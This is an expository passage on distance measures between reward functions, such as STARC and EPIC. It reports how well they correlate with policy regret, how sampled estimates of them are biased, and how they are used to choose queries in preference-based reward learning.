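*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats the result that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. Those factors can be large enough for the norm to matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues measured how well each of 223 distances correlated with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments.

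| Adjustment | Norm for dividing | Norm for distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARC, random reference policy | L1 | L1 | 0.873 |
| STARC, random reference policy | L2 | L2 | 0.856 |
| EPIC | L2 | L2 | 0.778 |
| EPIC | weighted L∞ | L∞ | 0.052 |

The size of an estimated distance can also mislead. In a simulated robot-arm task, the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself should be 0, but the estimate from samples was 0.90, because noise can only increase a sum of absolute values. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so they are safer for ranking candidates than for checking a distance against a threshold.

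Reward distances can also guide data collection. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) choose the question whose answer should make two random draws from the posterior agree most closely, under any measure of agreement the designer chooses. With EPIC as the measure, the learner avoids questions that only distinguish between weight vectors that rank policies the same way. On a synthetic task, an assistive robot and a language task, this approach was up to 85% better at learning rewards that transfer to new settings than the standard method, which reduces uncertainty about the weights.
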